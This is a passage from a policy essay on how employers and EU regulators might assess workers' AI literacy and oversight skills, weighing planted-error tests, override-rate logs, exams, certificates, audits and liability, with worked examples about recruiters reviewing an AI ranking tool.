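The retail chain could copy the method, but it would need a lot of applications. If 3% of them contained a planted error, the recruiter would have to process about 7,100 applications, as many as for 18 vacancies like the store manager one, to see 214 errors. That is the average number needed at the airport for a reliability of 0.8, and the number for recruitment may be higher or lower.

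Altering real people's files would also be hard to justify. A safer method is to add invented applicants to the pile and remove them before anyone sends invitations. Some airports do something similar for checked luggage, using prerecorded images of whole bags. If the tool ranks some of the invented applicants correctly, the employer can also count false alarms, which the airport data didn't allow.

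Planted errors can have side effects. A screener who has seen threats only in planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted threat. The recruiter might likewise treat the exercise as a game of finding the invented applicants. This is partly why airports still use covert tests.

### Supervisors and other judges

Supervisors' reports on trainee doctors seemed better for identifying serious problems than for ranking competent doctors. Similarly, a manager who sits beside the recruiter for an afternoon will probably notice if she never opens a CV, but he is less likely to be able to rank five competent recruiters. All five will also be more careful while he is there.

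It can also be hard to agree on whether a particular decision was wrong. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed the same 50 decisions by clinical AI systems, all of which the researchers' automated judge had classed as errors. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether the potential harm was at least moderate and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable.

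Kappa can look low when nearly all the cases are of one kind, as they may have been here, so these figures don't mean that clinicians can never recognise an AI error. But if the reviewer's verdict affects someone's job, two people should judge the decision separately, and the employer should check how often they agree before relying on either.

### What override rates mean

The easiest live evidence to collect is a log of what people do with the AI's recommendations. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a detailed one. The reviewer can approve an AI agent's draft, reject it, change it, abstain or escalate, and the log keeps the draft, the final version and the reason for any change. It also records the version of the AI model, so an employer can see whether overrides became more common after an update. The protocol distinguishes changes that better explain the AI's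 decision from those that replace it, because they point to different faults in the system.

An override rate on its own reveals very little. Suppose three recruiters each review 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them.

| | Carla | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sound ones overridden | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
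| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 80 | 120 |

Carla has a good system and pays attention. Dev has a worse system and misses most of its errors, and Eva would have done less harm by accepting everything. A manager who looked only at the override rate couldn't tell them apart.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies in which judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations. Some judges did better than the algorithm and others did worse. When researchers gave a model extra details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, its predictions became more accurate for the better judges and less accurate for the worse ones. Plausibly, the better judges used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the others overrode it for reasons that had little to do with the case.

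To interpret the rate, an employer has to find out which decisions were right, including those where the person agreed with the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. An independent reader would expect to find about eight wrong acceptances in a random sample of 100 of Dev's, and none in Carla's. If the reader finds no errors in a sample of 300, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all acceptances are wrong, assuming the reader recognises errors. Checking 300 acceptances at five minutes each takes 25 hours, which is practical for a whole department but not for every employee individually.

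*Data Governance* also recommends that people record a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If only overrides require an explanation, a hurried recruiter has another reason to accept the ranking. But with 36 seconds per application, she would probably paste the same sentence into every box. Setting a target for overrides would be worse, since she could meet it by swapping the candidates ranked 14th and 15th.

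### Privacy at work

These methods record how individuals work, and a detailed log does so minute by minute. In the EU such records are personal data, so data protection law limits which records an employer may collect and how long it may keep them. If the employer used another AI system to evaluate recruiters from their logs, that system might itself count as high-risk under the AI Act, whose high-risk employment uses include monitoring workers' performance.

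Staff should know that planted errors exist, though not necessarily when to expect them. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, and their scores still tracked the results of covert tests. Staff probably care more about what an employer does with the scores than about the monitoring itself. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives people a reason to learn what planted images look like. A recruiter who fears for her job may also stop reporting her own mistakes, which the employer needs to know about more than it needs her score.

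Often the employer doesn't need individual scores. Suppose 20 recruiters each see ten planted errors and catch about 80% of them. The margin of error on one recruiter's rate is around 25 percentage points, too wide to justify any decision about her. For the whole team it is under six points, so the employer could delete the names and still learn from the pooled result whether its oversight works. If the team catches too few errors, the cause is probably something the recruiters share, such as the deadline or the way the tool displays its ranking, and the employer can change that without knowing who missed what.

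## What literacy mandates should ask for

Employers can combine exams, practical tests and live checks as they choose, but lawmakers have to decide what to require of every employer, including those that will do only the minimum.

The EU has only partly made that decision. Article 4 now requires employers to support AI literacy, but leaves the detail to recommendations from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which every member state sits, and to practical examples from the Commission. The Commission was still developing the recommendations in September, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). When the Board met again on 18 November, member states described their own work on AI literacy, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not report that any recommendations were adopted. In early December, the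 Commission's list of documents endorsed by the Board still included none on AI literacy. The Board should next meet in early March.

The practical examples don't seem to be out either. The Bundesnetzagentur's list of EU support for employers includes a webinar, a collection of literacy practices and the questions and answers, but no examples of how to comply with the new wording. National authorities can still enforce the duty. *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), a guide for freelancers, quotes updated answers from the Commission that give 2 August 2026 as the start of supervision.

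### Five options

| Option | What a regulator would learn | Who carries the burden | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of training | Which measures the employer took, when and for whom | Every employer, lightly | Log hours to which nobody paid attention |
| A knowledge exam for everyone | Who could answer the questions on the day | All staff, especially weak readers and people unused to exams | Ask a chatbot, or let people resit an easy exam until they pass |
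| Practical assessment of overseers | Whether each overseer can catch errors in realistic work | Employers with high-risk systems, especially small ones | Reuse the same errors, or hint at what to look for |
| Audits of the organisation | Who decides what, with how much time, and how many errors get through | Employers, again especially small ones | Tidy the files and choose which cases the auditor sees |
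| Liability only | Nothing until someone complains or sues | Employers that do provable harm, and the victims who have to prove it | Settle quietly and keep few records |

A government can combine these, and the EU already combines several. But each has supporters who think it could do most of the work.

### Records of training

Training records take little work and fit the amended Article 4 closely, since employers must now take measures but need not reach a particular result. Clemens advises a freelancer to write a one-page note on which AI tools she uses, what could go wrong and what she does about it. He estimates that this takes thirty minutes, and suggests adding about half a page a year on what she has learned. That is surely enough for someone who translates brochures with a chatbot.

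The evidence is less favourable for firms with staff. In the San Diego phishing trial, having recently done the annual course made little difference to who clicked on phishing links. Most training sessions lasted only seconds, but everyone would still appear as trained in a training log.

Clemens's note is better than a log because it links each risk to a precaution. Interface suggests that employers similarly write down why the training they give people who use AI in their jobs suits each role and its risks. A regulator could also ask what the employer changed as a result of the training. For example, if the retail chain learned from its training sessions that recruiters never open the CVs, the regulator could ask whether it gave them more time. An employer can invent an answer, but its staff can contradict it, so the answer is harder to fake than an attendance list.

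### The case for an exam

Interface complains that the training market has no minimum quality, and that sellers have a strong incentive to offer courses that look compliant without testing whether anyone learned anything. An exam would fix part of this problem by showing the employer that a course failed if, for example, half the staff still don't know which chatbot they may use.

A written exam also takes less time than a practical test and treats everyone alike. A half-hour exam for 10,000 employees takes 5,000 hours of their time. A four-hour practical test would take 40,000 hours, plus marking time. The medical evidence gives some reason to prefer an exam to training without one, since doctors' exam scores predicted outcomes that supervisors' ratings and continuing education requirements did not.

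*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, goes further and would require people to pass an exam and get a licence before using any system that counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Studying for and passing the exam would take five to twelve hours in total. An international body such as ISO would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and companies that offer the systems would have to check that users are licensed. The proposal is partly modelled on an online ethics course that researchers must pass before they can get patient data from PhysioNet, a database at MIT.

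The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks, because learner drivers also have to show that they can drive. The proposal also predicts that if independent organisations issue the licences, "the most convenient and cheap licences will be most successful". It presents this as a route to quick adoption, but such competition would also lower standards. The proposal mainly targets misuse, which an exam can hardly prevent, since a fraudster can learn the right answers about fraud. The threat of losing the licence might deter her, but that benefit doesn't come from the exam.

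BCS, the British professional body for IT, has a more limited proposal: every technologist in a high-stakes role, particularly in AI, should be a registered professional who meets shared standards of competence and ethics. Rashik Parmar, speaking as its chief executive, compared these technologists with doctors, who can be struck off a register. AI professionals already affect people's life chances, he told Tech Monitor, "so why shouldn't they be licensed and registered too?"

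This is a better argument than the one for a universal exam, because a register comes with a code of conduct and someone who can remove people from it. But the register covers the people who build and install the ranking tool, not the recruiter who uses it. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, summarised in the Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 82% thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards, and 75% said they would trust an IT professional more if they were on a public register.

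That second figure is also a reason for caution, because people would presumably trust the register from its first day, before anyone could know whether registered professionals do less harm.

### What a weak certificate can do

The most serious risk of a certificate is misplaced trust. GASQ's *Why take the A4Q AI Essentials Exam?* promotes an exam for people in almost any office job and says that those who pass demonstrate that they "ensure transparency, data protection, and ethics in AI implementation". A written exam can't show that they do this. TÜV NORD Akademie, a German training company, has advertised a forthcoming online course for all staff as proof of competence under Article 4, which requires no such proof.

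Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. A recruiter catches 30 of them, and a colleague who rereads her work catches half of the other 20, so 10 get through. The employer then buys a course with a certificate, and afterward the recruiter catches 33. But because she has a certificate, her manager decides that nobody needs to reread her work any more, so 17 errors get through instead of 10, even though she catches more herself.

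Teaching to the test is another risk. The investment advisers behaved differently depending on how much of their exam covered ethics, so exam content evidently matters. If an AI exam has ten questions on how neural networks learn, courses will spend time on neural networks instead of practice in checking output. A company that sells both the course and the exam has less reason to ask anything its customers find hard.

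Exams also exclude people, sometimes the wrong ones. With a pass mark of 30 on the AICOS knowledge test, roughly 60% of people in informatics would pass but only a third of people in health and care, if scores in both groups were spread as widely as in the whole sample. A warehouse worker who reads the language of the exam poorly could fail for that reason alone. One commenter on the licence proposal thought such a scheme would more likely prevent business competition than promote safety. That fear is reasonable, given that the American teacher tests raised pay without any observable effect on quality.

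A certificate can also shift blame from the employer to the worker. If the recruiter overlooks the candidate in 212th place, her employer can use her certificate to show that she knew about automation bias, and may never have to account for giving her 36 seconds per application. BCS seems to have seen this problem, since it wants the chief executives and boards who decide on AI resources to share accountability.

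### Interface's three tiers

Interface wouldn't test everyone in the same way. Its brief of August 2026 sorts people by how much they work with AI and how much harm their mistakes could do, regardless of job title or seniority. The tiers are cumulative:

- Baseline: everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors. They should know which AI systems it uses and the general risks, such as made-up output and leaked data. The employer keeps a record of awareness training or something equivalent.
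- Operational: people who have to use AI in their jobs. They should know how their particular systems fail, how to check output and when to escalate. The employer keeps training records for each system, with the written reasons mentioned above. Someone who uses a chatbot now and then stays in the baseline tier until it becomes an integral part of her job.
- Oversight: people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. They should be able to recognise a malfunction, detect bias, and know when and how to override. The employer documents an assessment of their competence and reviews it at least once a year, or when the system changes.

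This puts the strictest requirements where a mistake does the most harm. It also fits the law, which will require competent overseers for high-risk systems but sets no particular level of AI literacy for anyone else.

But parts of the brief are out of date. In places it still describes a duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and it treats the amendment as a provisional deal, although the new wording had already been in force for four weeks. It also describes the duties for high-risk systems as in force, though they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The tiers don't depend on any of this, but an employer shouldn't use the brief to find out what Article 4 requires.

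A bigger gap is that Interface doesn't specify how to assess competence, so an employer could meet the top tier's requirement by documenting a quiz.

Interface also advises governments to wait before introducing a certificate. It argues that nobody has a validated way to measure what AI training achieves, so a certificate would lend "the look of rigour to untested courses". The same reasoning doesn't rule out assessing overseers, because an employer's own test needs less evidence behind it than a certificate does. An employer that tests its own recruiter on its own tool can check the result against her work and correct it. A certificate goes to clients and future employers who can't check it and who may use a different tool.

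The best argument against waiting is that private companies already sell certificates, so a government that waits leaves the market to them. A public standard might drive out the worst certificates. Governments could get some of that benefit sooner by making sellers disclose what share of candidates pass, whether anyone supervises the exam, and what evidence links scores to conduct at work, though many sellers would have no such evidence.

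### Practical tests for overseers

A practical test with planted errors is the obvious way to fill the gap in Interface's top tier. The evidence for it comes from other fields, mainly breast screening and driving. Nobody has yet shown that such a test predicts which AI errors people accept at work, so for now its results should guide training and supervision.

Small firms would struggle to design their own tests. If designing a test takes 200 hours, a firm with two recruiters spends 100 hours per recruiter. If 500 such firms use the same ranking tool and share one test, that falls to 12 minutes per recruiter. The tool's provider is well placed to build the test because it knows where the tool fails, but it would be tempted to leave out embarrassing failures. A trade association or regulator could add errors that users have reported.

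Interface wants governments to commission a validated measure together with industry, training providers and research bodies. That needn't be expensive: a study of 200 recruiters, like the one outlined earlier, would need about 6,700 hours of rereading, or €268,000 at €40 an hour. It would make sense to spend that much to find out whether a test predicts anything before requiring millions of people to take one.

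### Audits and liability

Audits have the best evidence of an effect on actual harm, although it comes from workplaces that volunteered for a safety standard unrelated to AI. Audits can also fail if someone misleads the auditor, as an official misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt. An auditor of the retail chain should therefore pick the vacancies herself, at random, and talk to recruiters without their managers present. If she tests how many planted errors a team catches, she should take the errors from a collection the chain hasn't seen, because an employer that plants its own will be tempted to plant easy ones.

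Cost limits how widely a government can require audits. An audit that costs €8,000 comes to €8 per employee in a firm of 1,000 and €800 per employee in a firm of ten. It makes sense to require audits from large deployers of high-risk systems and to check a small sample of the smaller ones each year.

The case for relying on liability alone starts from how little anyone knows about the other options. An employer that has to pay for the harm it causes will look for whatever prevents the most harm, whether that is training, a second reader or a better tool. A café that uses a chatbot to write its menus will rightly spend almost nothing on prevention. The Commission came close to this position in November 2025, when it proposed dropping the general duty on companies. The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026), an op-ed, criticised the weakening of the rules as a threat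 to the EU's trust-based approach to AI. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a provider of free courses, welcomed the fact that the duty survived in a milder form.

Liability fails when people don't know that anyone has harmed them. Suppose careless oversight of the ranking tool costs 100 applicants €5,000 each in lost earnings, €500,000 in all. If two of them find out and win full compensation, the employer pays €10,000. A €50,000 programme that prevented half of the harm would save applicants €250,000 but the employer only about €5,000, so the employer has no financial reason to buy it. Liability should work better for a wrong drug dose, because the patient's family will ask questions.

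A literacy duty and liability can also support each other. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's note on the older wording, warns that people affected by a breach of the duty may sue. Anyone who sues will need evidence, which is a reason to require records and logs even where a regulator never reads them. But an employer that measures its own errors creates evidence against itself, and its lawyers may tell it to stop measuring. Regulators could ease this concern by treating employers more leniently when they find, report and act on their errors.

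### When people should be tested again

Sellers of AI certificates already set expiry dates. TÜV AUSTRIA Akademie's *Zertifizierungsprogramm zum/zur zertifizierten KI Manager/in TÜV*, the rules for an AI manager certificate, requires renewal every three years through either at least eight teaching units of further training or a written exam. TÜV NORD Akademie's *Veranstaltungsempfehlungen für die Rezertifizierung KI-Spezialist (TÜV®)* also calls for eight units, plus at least one AI project since the last certificate and up-to-date knowledge of the AI Act. The project requirement is a step towards evidence of practice, though a person can take part in a project and do the work badly. *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes a permanent licence but notes that fast progress in AI might justify a time limit.

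Any fixed renewal interval suits a law or a general body of knowledge better than a particular tool. If the supplier updates the ranking system every four months, someone who renews after three years has worked with nine versions. Interface's rule, a review every year or when the system changes, is closer to what overseers need.

The recruiter doesn't need a new test after every update. The employer can keep a set of old applications with known answers and run them through the new version. If it makes the same kinds of mistake as before, her earlier test result is still useful evidence, but if it makes new kinds, she needs a short test on those. The old applications may not reveal every new fault, so someone also has to reread a sample of live decisions in the first weeks after the update.

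A recruiter who moves to another kind of vacancy or returns after a long absence may also need a new test, even if the system is the same. Live results are another good reason to retest, as they are for airport screeners. If a recruiting team's catch rate falls, the employer could check the deadline before checking the recruiters.

### Which assessment for which role

The table sets out what the evidence supports for different people. The ratings in the last column are judgements, and there is little direct evidence about AI itself in any row.

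| Role | Suitable assessment | Evidence that it indicates safe practice |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional chatbot users | Briefing on approved tools and data rules, with a few questions and immediate correction | Weak, but probably useful where people simply don't know the rules |
| Staff who rely on AI output every day | Practice on real output from their own system, with feedback and no pass mark | Weak: a few experiments, mostly with pupils or simple tasks |
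| Overseers of high-risk systems | Practical test with planted errors and sound output, plus some written scenarios | Moderate from driving and breast screening; none from AI at work |
| Supervisors of AI agents | Simulated task with limited permissions and a change of plan halfway through | Very weak: nobody has validated such a test |
| Technologists in high-stakes roles | Long supervised exam and a register with a code of conduct | Fairly good from medicine, mixed from law; none from AI |
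| Managers who choose and set up AI systems | Review of their actual decisions, with independent legal advice | Weak: mainly cases such as Robodebt |
| Whole teams | Pooled catch rates and rereading of accepted output | Fairly good from airports; none from AI |

This suggests that the EU should set a modest general literacy duty and a demanding one for high-risk systems. In its practical examples, the Commission could show small firms a one-page note like Clemens's and state that they need no exam. For deployers of high-risk systems, the Board could recommend that the evidence of an overseer's competence include a sample of her work, and that the employer record how much time she has and what she may override without permission.

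The Board could also name the results that would justify a certificate later. A reasonable minimum would be a study, run by someone who doesn't sell the test, which finds that people who pass accept fewer AI errors in live work than people who fail, and a randomised trial which finds fewer errors where employers require the test. No overseer has to meet the stricter rules until December 2027, which leaves about a year to run the first study.
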